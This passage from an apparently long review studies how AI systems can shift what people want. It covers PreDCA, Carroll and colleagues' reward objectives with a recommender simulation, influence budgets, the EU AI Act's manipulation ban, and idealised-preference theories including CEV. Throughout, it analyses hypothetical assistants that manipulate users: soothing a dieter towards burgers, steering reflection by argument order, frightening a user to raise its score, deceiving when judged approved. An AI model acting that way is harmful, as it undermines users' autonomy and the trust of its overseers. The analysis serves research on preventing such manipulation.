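3. It infers what the user wants from actions they took before the AI existed, and helps them get it. It can combine several people's wants if there is more than one user.

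Nothing the AI does can change what the user did before it existed, so it has no incentive to manipulate them into wanting something easier. Under Kosoy's method, the AI is also supposed to learn what the user wants by finding them within its model of the world and studying their behaviour there, so there are no ratings or instructions for it to tamper with.

The third step needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to wants. As Soto describes it, the AI looks for a simple goal that the user's actions serve well. If someone picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket, "pick red things" is a better explanation than a goal listing those four items in that order. Requiring that actions serve the goal well rules out the mirror-image account of Alice, in which she hates healthy meals and pursues the opposite of what she wants, but it assumes that people are fairly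 good at getting what they want. Soto expects goals that include people's biases to be more complicated than their real values, so preferring simple goals would remove the biases. The case of the smart pantry's owner is a reason not to rely on this, since "eat Doritos" is a very simple goal.

The main criticism is that the second step picks out too many precursors. The person who switched the AI on is a precursor, but so is their cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and so are any distant aliens who could have invaded long ago. One suggestion is to choose an agent whose actions can affect the AI very quickly, such as someone in the same room. Another is to use a rough model of human thinking to exclude precursors that aren't human. When Kosoy proposed the method, she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier and said that doing so would need ideas from outside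 computer science.

Misidentifying the user could be worse than misreading one of the user's wants, because the AI would be competently serving somebody else. Soto gives the example of an attacker who simulates the AI's whole world. Even if no such attacker exists, an AI that prefers simple explanations may take the simulation seriously if it is simpler to describe than our universe. The AI could then decide that its real precursor is whoever runs the simulation. Kosoy later suggested discarding any hypothesis that yields no user or several, and hoped to prove that the method resists such attacks.

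The user may not get a chance to correct the error. Kosoy acknowledges that once the AI is confident it has identified the user and their goals, it will defer to the user only as far as those goals require. An AI with tailcalled's stop button would at least let people turn it off for reasons it didn't understand. Soto adds that PreDCA works only if serving what people alive now want leaves room for later moral development, or if we would be content with whatever it locked in.

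## Using the person before the AI, or without it, as the standard

Kosoy's method relies on what people wanted before the AI existed, and uninfluenceable learning relies on what they would have told a default AI. In both cases the AI can't change the standard it is judged by, but that standard may still be a bad one for the person who lives with the results.

### Holding to the earlier self

Carroll and colleagues call the first standard initial reward. The AI scores every step, however far in the future, by what the person thought at the start:

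Σ_t R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state when the AI begins. Developers do something similar when they learn a model of someone's preferences once and then train a system to maximise it over long conversations. For Alice, this works as she asked, because the assistant refuses her later requests for fast food and gains nothing by soothing her.

This standard works less well for Charlie, who endorses unhealthy thought patterns when he first uses a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained on his preferences at that point would probably keep encouraging those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Bob's case is more extreme, because if the AI first meets him as a conspiracy theorist, his initial reward favours showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he returns to his natural state, in which he wants to be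 left alone, the best policy under that reward is to convert him again. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because the AI will have kept him in a state in which he asks for more conspiracy theories.

Initial reward can also give an AI reason to change the person it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it. An assistant that follows his initial ratings should still get him writing and keep him at it, although he will then rate every step of that life at −10. Twenty steps would total −200 by his ratings at the time, and the assistant would ignore this loss. The loss has no limit, since the same example works with −1,000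 in place of −10.

An AI that ignores changes in people's preferences can still have a reason to cause them, because what someone wants now may be available only to a person who no longer wants it, as in Derek's case. One could defend the assistant by saying that Derek knew poetry might make him unhappy and chose it anyway. But a friend who had encouraged him would presumably listen when he said he hated it, while an assistant that maximises his initial ratings has no reason to.

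### The person as they would have become

People also change without AI, and a standard can allow for that. Natural shifts reward replaces the initial state with the states the person would have passed through if the AI had always done nothing:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Here π_noop is the do-nothing policy. The score for each step is an average over the states the person might have been in by then, weighted by how likely each was.

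Suppose Alice asks for a burger after six months. If she still wants to diet, she rates being served the burger at −10 and being refused it at 4. If she has given up dieting, she rates them at 5 and −6. Suppose also that, without the assistant, there was a 30 per cent chance that she would have given up by now. Serving the burger then scores 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 5 = −5.5, and refusing scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1, so the assistant refuses. It would serve the burger if that chance were above 56 per cent. The real Alice's current preference matters only as evidence of what she would have wanted without the assistant.

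This standard allows people to change, but it doesn't allow for helping them develop better than they would have alone. It also works badly for Derek. He would have kept dreaming of poetry without the AI, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones, and the assistant pushes him into the same unhappy life.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter objective, constrained real-time reward. The AI maximises what the person thinks at each step, but it may choose only policies that satisfy

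P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

This standard requires every path the person's mind might take to be exactly as likely with the AI as without it. It protects Derek, because turning him into a poet would change him. But it forbids so much that doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples. It would make a tutor or therapy chatbot useless, since their purpose is to change people.

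The constraint also has a loophole, because it only compares probabilities. Suppose Alice would have had an even chance of giving up her diet. The assistant could toss a coin and soothe her until she gives up if it lands heads, or keep her on the diet if it lands tails. By this definition it hasn't influenced her, although it decided what she came to want. Unriggable learning processes have the same loophole.

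### Estimating the shifts in a simulation

Both objectives require an estimate of how people would have changed without the AI. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate this from ordinary viewing records. They tested it on simulated users because nobody can check such estimates against real users' true preferences.

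At each step, a simulated user sees a list of items and picks one. Preferences and items are both directions on a circle, and a user values an item more the closer it is to their preference. Users' preferences start at around 130 degrees. The researchers made choices more predictable for users with preferences near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting preferences there. Preferences change according to a version of Bernheim and colleagues' model of chosen preferences, in which people drift towards outlooks that suit what they expect to see.

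The estimation method infers users' preferences from their choices because it cannot observe the preferences directly. A neural network takes the lists a user saw and the items they picked, and estimates their next preferences. A fixed formula converts that estimate into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users picked. The method forecasts the effect of a new recommender by simulation. The recommender offers a list, the trained model picks an item, and this simulated step is added to the user's history before the next list is offered.

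The fixed formula is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so the method depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. When the researchers supplied a somewhat inaccurate formula, the estimates remained fairly accurate, but the predictions of users' choices got worse. A company could check for worse predictions in real data, but it couldn't detect a wrong formula that predicts choices as well as the right one.

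Ideally, the researchers would have compared people's preferences under each recommender with the preferences they would develop if they knew about all the available content and could choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers instead used a recommender that picks items at random, which at least doesn't steer anyone. They called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". This roughly approximates having no recommender, because a random feed is also an unusual experience.

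They then asked how engaging users' choices would have been under three sets of preferences: their current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have had with random recommendations. Some recommenders maximised only engagement under current preferences, while others, which the paper calls penalised, maximised the sum of all three.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
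|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans one step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans for the long term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users' preferences far from where they started and into one region. There, users chose things that would have had negative value to the people they would otherwise have been. The penalty kept users much closer to their initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30 per cent for the long-term recommender, which a company might consider large.

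The higher sums are not surprising, since the penalised recommenders were built to maximise them. A better test is whether the method works without access to the users' true psychology. When the researchers trained long-term recommenders on the learned model of users, the penalised one scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, more than twice its true score. An audit based on that model would have ranked the two correctly but greatly understated how badly the harmful one performed.

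The researchers also designed the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they note that real preferences may change in more complicated ways, for example because people's beliefs about the world change. The experiment is good evidence that companies could in principle estimate and penalise such shifts, but it doesn't show whether the natural shifts are the ones people should want.

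### Giving every possible self a veto

In their later paper, Carroll and colleagues try to avoid choosing a single authoritative self. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the ratings of a person in state θ. The rule covers every state of mind that some AI policy could bring about, including those that never occur. Their ParetoUD objective then chooses, from the policies that pass, one that nobody could improve for one self without making it worse for another.

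Suppose Alice has only two possible selves, and we score each option relative to the assistant doing nothing.

| What the assistant does | Alice who wants to diet | Alice who has given up | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Reminds her to drink water | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Finds tastier salads | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Refuses all fast food | 5 | −8 | No |
| Soothes her and orders burgers | −10 | 6 | No |

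ParetoUD chooses the salads, which are at least as good as the water reminders for both Alices and better for one of them. It would be fine if the tastier salads also made her care more about her health, because both Alices prefer the result to having no assistant. Any of the other objectives Carroll and colleagues compare may leave some version of a person worse off than if the system had never existed.

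If every alternative to inaction would leave at least one reachable self worse off, the rule permits only inaction. Natural Bob rates being shown a conspiracy 110 points below being left alone, so the AI must leave him alone. Diana's case has the same structure, so the rule also forbids nudges to exercise, even though she is glad of them afterwards. If the rule permits no useful action, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system at all.

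Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real settings. The problem also grows with the AI's abilities, because a more persuasive AI can bring about more versions of a person and has to satisfy them all. If it could turn Alice into someone who resents any help with food, that one version of her would be enough to stop it from serving anything, even salads. Bernheim and Rangel's rule about choices is too permissive instead, since one contrary choice can be enough to let an AI serve burgers.

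### Problems with doing nothing as a baseline

Natural shifts reward, constrained reward and ParetoUD all compare the AI with one that does nothing. Max Harms used a similar comparison in a formula for corrigibility that he later withdrew. It multiplies how much an AI empowers a person by how similar the person's values are to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Similarity ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical values.

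Suppose an AI that helps Alice with practical tasks scores 10 for empowerment and 1 for similarity. Talking to her about the history of philosophy as well might raise her empowerment to 12, but it might also change some of her values and lower the similarity to 0.8. The product of the two scores would fall from 10 to 9.6, so the AI avoids the subject. Harms recognised that the formula discourages even harmless conversations like this one. He added that an AI might brainwash people into unlearning whatever they had learned because of the AI.

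The comparison also prevents an AI from protecting people against other manipulators, because a person's development without the AI still includes the influence of advertisers, cults and other companies' AIs. Suppose a propagandist would win Alice over if her AI did nothing. The baseline Alice then believes the propaganda, and an AI that protects the real Alice moves her away from that baseline. When a reader raised this objection, Harms agreed and added that the AI couldn't even let Alice use its tools to defend herself, and that in the extreme case it might manipulate her on the propagandist's behalf.

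Harms suggested comparing over a much shorter time. Each minute, the AI would have a tiny chance, such as 1 in 10³⁰, of freezing for that minute. The baseline is what Alice would value if the AI had just frozen, which is almost the same as what she valued before. The AI could protect her from the propagandist, for example by building her a fortress when she asks for one. But a baseline that moves with Alice misses slow influence. If the assistant soothes her a little every day, her values are never far from what they were a minute ago. Farquhar and colleagues' agents have a similar weakness when they start each decision from the person's current state.

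Doing nothing is also hard to define in practice. A recommender that did nothing would show a blank page. If Alice's assistant did nothing, she would probably use a competitor's, so the baseline would be how she developed with another AI. If every company used its competitors as the baseline, each could conclude that its own product had almost no influence, even if the products together changed what everyone wanted. And someone who has used AI since childhood has no pre-AI self to use as the standard. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and argue that developers should be most cautious about influence where it is hardest to define. That is sensible, but it still leaves developers without a baseline.

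### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will change what people want, and propose limiting how much. Designers first choose a reference policy π₀ to suit the context. In some settings this could be minimal intervention, but for an AI tutor it might be a human tutor. An AI that changed its pupils in the same way as a good human teacher would then use none of its budget. The gap at time t is

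Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

where d measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the two policies. The AI must keep the sum of all the gaps below a total budget B, and each gap below a limit δ_max.

Suppose Alice's concern for her health, on a scale from 0 to 1, would stay at 0.8 without the assistant. The assistant lowers it by 0.02 a week for ten weeks, so the weekly gaps grow from 0.02 to 0.20 and add up to 1.1. A budget of 1.5 for the total and a limit of 0.25 for any one gap would allow this, as well as any conversation about philosophy that has a modest effect.

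If Alice's concern then stays at 0.6, the gap uses up another 0.20 of the budget every week, even though the assistant is no longer changing anything. After two more weeks the budget is gone, and the assistant can comply only by returning her concern to 0.8. That might be welcome here, but it would be harmful if she valued the change, and it resembles the brainwashing that worried Harms. Designers could avoid this by counting only new changes against the budget. Comparing averages is a separate flaw, because an AI that was equally likely to push someone to either political extreme could leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget.

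A budget limits the amount of influence, not the kind. A change produced by lies uses as much of the budget as an equal change produced by good arguments, so Kanwal and Tran add other constraints, including one against making people's factual beliefs less accurate. They leave open the size of the budget and the choice of baseline, and they accept that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. The budget is still more practical than requiring no influence, because it leaves room for teaching and ordinary conversation. But someone has to decide, outside the formula, that a human tutor is an acceptable influence and a propagandist is not.

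### The same test in European law

The European Union's AI Act also compares people with what they would have done otherwise. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative AI systems, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
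3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken".
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act doesn't define "otherwise". It could mean without the AI system, or with the same system but without the manipulative technique. The second reading seems to fit the wording better, because the techniques themselves must impair the decision. It also avoids some of the trouble with a do-nothing baseline. For example, a discussion of the history of philosophy may completely change what someone goes on to do without impairing their ability to decide.

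The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission looks for a plausible or reasonably likely causal link. This matters because nobody can observe what a particular person would otherwise have decided. A controlled experiment like the one by Sabour and colleagues might establish a plausible link, though it could not prove what any one person would have done.

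Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and depends on the context. The guidelines also count dark patterns, interface designs that trick or pressure users, as manipulative techniques when they are likely to cause such harm. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices Under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines aren't binding, but authorities and courts will probably find them persuasive. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the penalties for breaking it since 2 August 2025.

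In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act, adding bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The wording on manipulation did not change, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

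The amendment also clarified who enforces the rules. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in its corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. These systems should include many of the chatbots and recommenders most able to influence people at scale. When national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, the office has four months to tell them whether it will.

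It is unclear whether Article 5 would protect Alice. She would not have gone back to burgers without the assistant's influence, and the damage to her health could be significant. If the assistant misled her about the risk, it probably impaired her ability to make an informed decision. But if it only made her care less about the risk, its developer could argue that she knew all the relevant facts when she ordered. The developer could also argue that the soothing was not purposefully manipulative, because nobody planned it and the assistant learned it from her ratings.

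## What a person would want after full information and reflection

A long tradition in philosophy holds that a person's real preferences are the ones they would have under ideal conditions, usually with full information and time to reflect. On this view, neither what Alice wanted before the assistant arrived nor what she would have wanted without it determines what she really prefers, because she could have been ignorant or hasty in both cases. A developer who argues that Alice knew all the relevant facts when she ordered has not shown that she met these conditions, because she may never have pictured the risks clearly or thought them through.

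In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) illustrates the appeal of this view with someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. Sobel traces the view to John Stuart Mill, who trusted the judgment of people fully acquainted with both options, and lists Henry Sidgwick, John Harsanyi and John Rawls among its later supporters.

### From ideal observer to ideal adviser

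In his 1952 paper on the ideal observer, Roderick Firth proposed that an act is morally right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Because the observer is no particular person, its approval might show that Alice's diet is right without showing that she wants it.

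In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test of the actual person's desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence the person through evaluative language, personal prestige, rewards, or induced feelings such as relaxation. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

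Brandt's test can detect changes that Bernheim and Rangel's test for misunderstanding would miss. Alice may know the risks of eating burgers but seldom think about them, because the assistant has taught her not to worry. If picturing those risks every evening for a month would end her desire for burgers, the desire is irrational by Brandt's standard.

However, stubborn desires pass Brandt's test too easily. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly early in life that no information will remove them, and he counted these as rational. Sennett objects that this would include the craving of an alcoholic who has lost his family and his job and still can't stop. A heroin craving could pass too. An AI that had to justify its influence by Brandt's test would therefore do better to create compulsions than false beliefs. Sennett suggests calling a desire non-rational if facts neither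 weaken nor strengthen it, but this doesn't tell an AI whether to satisfy such a desire.

In 1986, Peter Railton recast the ideal self as an adviser. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes summarise this as "what my souped-up self would want for me". The words "for me" matter because a fully informed person is in a different situation from the actual one. A fully informed Alice would not need a nutrition course, but she would probably want the real Alice to take one. She might also keep burgers in her own freezer but advise the real Alice, who eats them when she is tired, not to keep any.

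David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that our desires make things good for us should prefer idealised desires to actual ones. We check a watch's batteries because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if a person's reaction under ideal conditions is what makes something good for them, there is no independent answer that better conditions would help them find. This is awkward if an AI conducts the reflection, because nobody could check its result against such an answer.

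Sobel replies that the information is meant to show people what their options would really be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers can cleanse the person's palate and vary the order of the flavours without already knowing which one the person prefers.

### Knowing what every life is like

Ice cream flavours are easy to compare because trying one doesn't change which ones you like. Norlin (1995), in a review of Connie Rosati's work on full-information theories, explains why whole lives are harder to compare. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only by already being the right sort of person for it. Rosati argues that an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable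 that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

Sobel made a related argument in 1994, and *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by gwern, sets out its structure. Suppose a judge lives through all of a person's possible lives in turn and remembers each one. The judge can't learn what it is like to grow up in a remote village and know nothing else, because memories of other lives would spoil the experience. Wiping the judge's memory between lives solves that problem, but then the judge gives each verdict from a different point of view, and it isn't clear how to combine the verdicts.

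Several replies relax the standard. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis gwern discusses, thinks a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as everyday comparisons can. Anton Tupa argues that a judge could assess a life from the facts about it, without adopting the point of view of the person living it. A commenter on the post says that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we can call the lives incomparable, just as we accept that some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't prove a fully informed adviser impossible. Rosati might even accept a theory that required only that the person know everything they are capable of knowing.

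These replies seem good enough to defend the theory, but they are less useful to an AI that has to act. Even if the AI declines to rank two lives Alice could lead, helping her every day will probably make one of them more likely.

Rosati also argues that an ideal self may care about things that mean nothing to the actual person. Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, but if she has none herself, the adviser's wishes may not move her, any more than a chocolate lover's wishes would move someone who hates chocolate. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies to a related objection from Rosati by treating people's ideals as part of what motivates them. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her adviser's empathy connects with something she already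 cares about. This reply doesn't help if she has no such ideal, or if an AI has talked her out of it.

### The same arguments in a different order

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that people can represent the same facts in many ways, and that the representation they use may affect what they end up wanting. A table of heart-disease rates and a film about one patient's last year might both be accurate, but they would probably affect Alice differently. Rosati raises the same concern about the order in which a person learns the facts.

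A small example shows how the order in which a person hears arguments can matter. Let Alice's view be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much weight she gives to health when it conflicts with pleasure. She keeps to her diet if the number is above 0.5 and orders burgers if it is below. She starts at 0.5. One argument, about the harm illness would do her, supports a weight of 0.9. Another, about enjoying the years she has, supports 0.1. If the weight an argument supports is within 0.5 of her current view, she moves halfway towards it. Otherwise, she disregards the argument.

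| Stage | Health argument first | Pleasure argument first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the first argument | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After the second argument | 0.7 (rejects it) | 0.3 (rejects it) |
| After hearing both again | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After many repetitions | Close to 0.9 | Close to 0.1 |

Both versions of Alice have heard the same arguments, and hearing them again only makes each more certain. Each finds the other's favourite argument far-fetched and would say that her own reflection went well. Both desires survive all the available information, so Brandt's test gives no way to choose between them.

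The result depends on how Alice listens. If she waited until she had heard both arguments and then gave them equal weight, she would stay at 0.5 in either order. If she moved halfway towards every argument, however extreme it seemed, her view would end up swinging between about 0.37 and 0.63, depending on which argument she had heard last. Whether order matters therefore depends on the person's psychology, and full information doesn't change that.

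There is evidence that the order of questions affects real people's answers. Armstrong's post *Our values are underdefined changeable and manipulable* cites an American survey from around 1950. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36 per cent of people said yes. When interviewers asked beforehand whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union, 73 per cent said yes to the question about communist journalists. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the order decided the answer for at least 37 per cent of people.

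### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known attempt to make idealised preferences the goal of an AI. It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

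Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes they would share. Yudkowsky includes growing up together because people develop by interacting, and a person extrapolated alone in a padded cell would be unrealistic. But people who interact also persuade each other, and he allows that the extrapolation may have to leave out some kinds of social influence.

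He describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Alice has a lot of it if half the possible orders of argument lead her to burgers and half to salads.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would agree about box B at once, but he might find the wishes of his remote future self incomprehensible.

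When what a person would want is too unpredictable and contradictory, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky thinks different reasonable ways of extrapolating people's wishes might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion, and he accepts this as long as the result is a good place to live. He intended CEV as a starting procedure that people's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or abolish. That makes the programmers' mistakes less permanent, but the starting procedure still has to interpret those wishes.

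Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, doubts that people have definite values to extrapolate. The paper calls values underdefined when people have no strong opinion and their answer depends on how someone words the question. Values are changeable because they shift with social pressure, new roles and new information, usually without the person noticing. They are manipulable because a capable human or AI can exploit weaknesses in how people think to push them in a chosen direction. Armstrong thinks that most people in the survey had a mild attachment to both press freedom and their country, that the first question made one of these more prominent, and that it would be a mistake to ask for their real view.

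A commenter replies that people's values look messy mainly because people are bad at predicting consequences, and that someone who could live for a while with each option would have much firmer preferences. This is plausible for choosing a flat or a job, but Sobel's difficulty arises when the options would change the person comparing them.

Armstrong's argument implies that if people's future values depend on accidents, such as which argument they hear first, an AI that controls the accidents can control the values. But if designers don't let people learn from such accidents, people's values remain underdefined and the AI has no definite goal. Any solution will therefore involve a value judgement. Armstrong gives the example of whether people show their true values when drunk. He suggests asking whether you want them to, which you will probably decide while sober.

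More recent proposals for AI tend to avoid a single endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help us discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that extrapolating human flourishing leads to a coherent result, and aims instead at the many different goals people pursue now.

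### Steering the reflection

An AI that helps someone reflect can choose the result without lying. If Alice's assistant again scores more for burgers than for salads, it only has to present the pleasure argument first. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an "indifferent" agent that has no motive to manipulate what it learns about people's values. But even that agent would have to present the arguments in some order. If people construct their preferences through interaction, as Kanwal and Tran argue, the conversation will help to produce the preference it is meant to uncover.

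The AI could predict Alice's reflection instead of conducting it. This protects the real Alice from being persuaded by the AI, but the AI can still choose the order in which the simulated Alice hears the arguments, unless the designers fix the order, the arguments and the starting point in advance. If they do, the outcome is a fact the AI can't change, as in uninfluenceable learning. But in the example, whoever fixes the order also decides whether Alice "really" wants burgers, perhaps without realising it.

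A better approach is to run the reflection along many independent paths and act only where they lead to the same conclusion. Ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so the AI would have to work from a sample. In the example, the two orders lead to different conclusions, so the AI would leave the choice to Alice. This seems sensible, although it means the method gives no answer to the kind of question that reflection was supposed to settle.

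Agreement can also be misleading. Suppose months of soothing lowered Alice's starting point from 0.5 to 0.35. The health argument, at 0.9, is now 0.55 away, so she rejects it even if she hears it first. The pleasure argument is only 0.25 away, so she accepts it. Both orders now lead her towards 0.1. They agree because both begin with a person the AI has already influenced, and a designer who checked only for agreement would mistake the result for a settled preference.

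Independent paths would therefore need different starting points as well as different orders. They would also need arguments from different sources, since an AI that wrote all of them could make one side's easier to accept. One starting point could be Alice as she was before the assistant arrived. This would reveal the disagreement in the example, but it would bring back the difficulties of using the earlier Alice as a standard.

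As another safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes requiring less agreement for a "no" than for a "yes". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. This is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. The rule would limit the damage an AI could do by steering the reflection towards a "yes", though the AI could still block almost anything by steering it towards a "no". In the same paper, Yudkowsky also questions whether to include such rules from the start, because they could make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to correct.

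*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) requires accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, regardless of what people would want on reflection. It objects that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) depends on what people would want "all the way down". A CEV agent would therefore deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity would approve of a well-meant deception. Developers can check some of the paper's requirements today, which is an advantage over CEV. But an honesty rule would not stop an assistant from presenting two sound arguments in the order that best serves its own goals.

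### An ideal that nobody reaches

The AI can tell Fred where the diamond is and find out at once whether he wants box B, but it can't check what he would want if he knew everything. Don Loeb, who largely agrees with Sobel, argues that learning enough could take lifetimes. Carroll and colleagues' analysis covers only states of mind that some AI policy could bring about, and being fully informed may not be one of them. The further the AI extrapolates, the harder it is to tell a good prediction from a mistaken or steered one.

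Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he points out that people in 1800 would have been horrified by much of the year 2000, including some things we regard as moral progress. A judge who rejects whatever is shocking would block good changes along with bad ones. He recommends that people helping a friend not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. An assistant that followed this rule would be much easier to check, but Alice might readily agree to burgers once she had been soothed.

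Even if designers identified the ideal preferences correctly, an AI that maximised them could make the actual person less like the ideal one. Carroll and colleagues call this objective privileged reward and give CEV as one example. It works like initial reward, except that the AI scores every step by the state of mind the designers treat as correct. Suppose a calm, fully informed Alice rates a week of healthy eating at 10 and a week of burgers at 6. If the assistant keeps the real Alice calm and well informed, she eats healthily in seven weeks out of ten, which averages 8.8. If it frightens her and hides reassuring facts, she eats healthily every week, which averages 10. The assistant therefore scores higher by making the real Alice anxious and ignorant, even though the ratings come from a calm, informed version of her.

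A designer could reply that the ideal Alice would also object to the fear. If she took 3 points off every frightened week, the score would fall to 7 and the assistant would leave the real Alice calm. This reply works only if the designers have captured everything the ideal Alice would object to. And if the ideal Alice approved of the fear, anyone who treated her ratings as final would have to approve of it too.

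## Endorsement, history and adaptation as tests of authentic preference

Philosophers of autonomy ask which of a person's actual desires are really her own, not which desires she would have under ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that autonomy in its basic sense must be something most adults have. A test that nearly everyone's desires would fail is therefore too strict.

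A hypothetical user, Nadia, installed a video app a year ago to get running tips and watched it for ten minutes a day. The company had trained the app's feed to maximise viewing time, and the feed gradually replaced the running clips with celebrity gossip, often cut into parts that end on a cliff-hanger. Nadia now watches for 90 minutes a day. She enjoys the gossip, is glad she does, and says the running clips were always a bit dull. She knows that the feed responds to what she watches, but not that it was trained to keep her watching. Nothing it showed her was false, and she would lose the taste for gossip within weeks if she deleted the app. Does she really want the gossip?

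### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The best-known test comes from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971). People have first-order desires to do things and second-order desires about which desires to have. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug so that he can understand them, while making sure he can never take it. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a certain desire to move her to act.

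Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and always fails to resist it. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will. The "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, because he would act on the craving whatever he wanted, but according to Frankfurt he still takes the drug freely, because the craving is also the desire he wants to act on.

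Frankfurt was writing about free will and responsibility, but a feed could use his test. It would keep showing Nadia the gossip but withhold it from an unwilling viewer who also watches for 90 minutes a day. Franklin and colleagues think any ethical framework for preference change needs such meta-preferences, but warn that a weak one should not automatically override a strong first-order preference.

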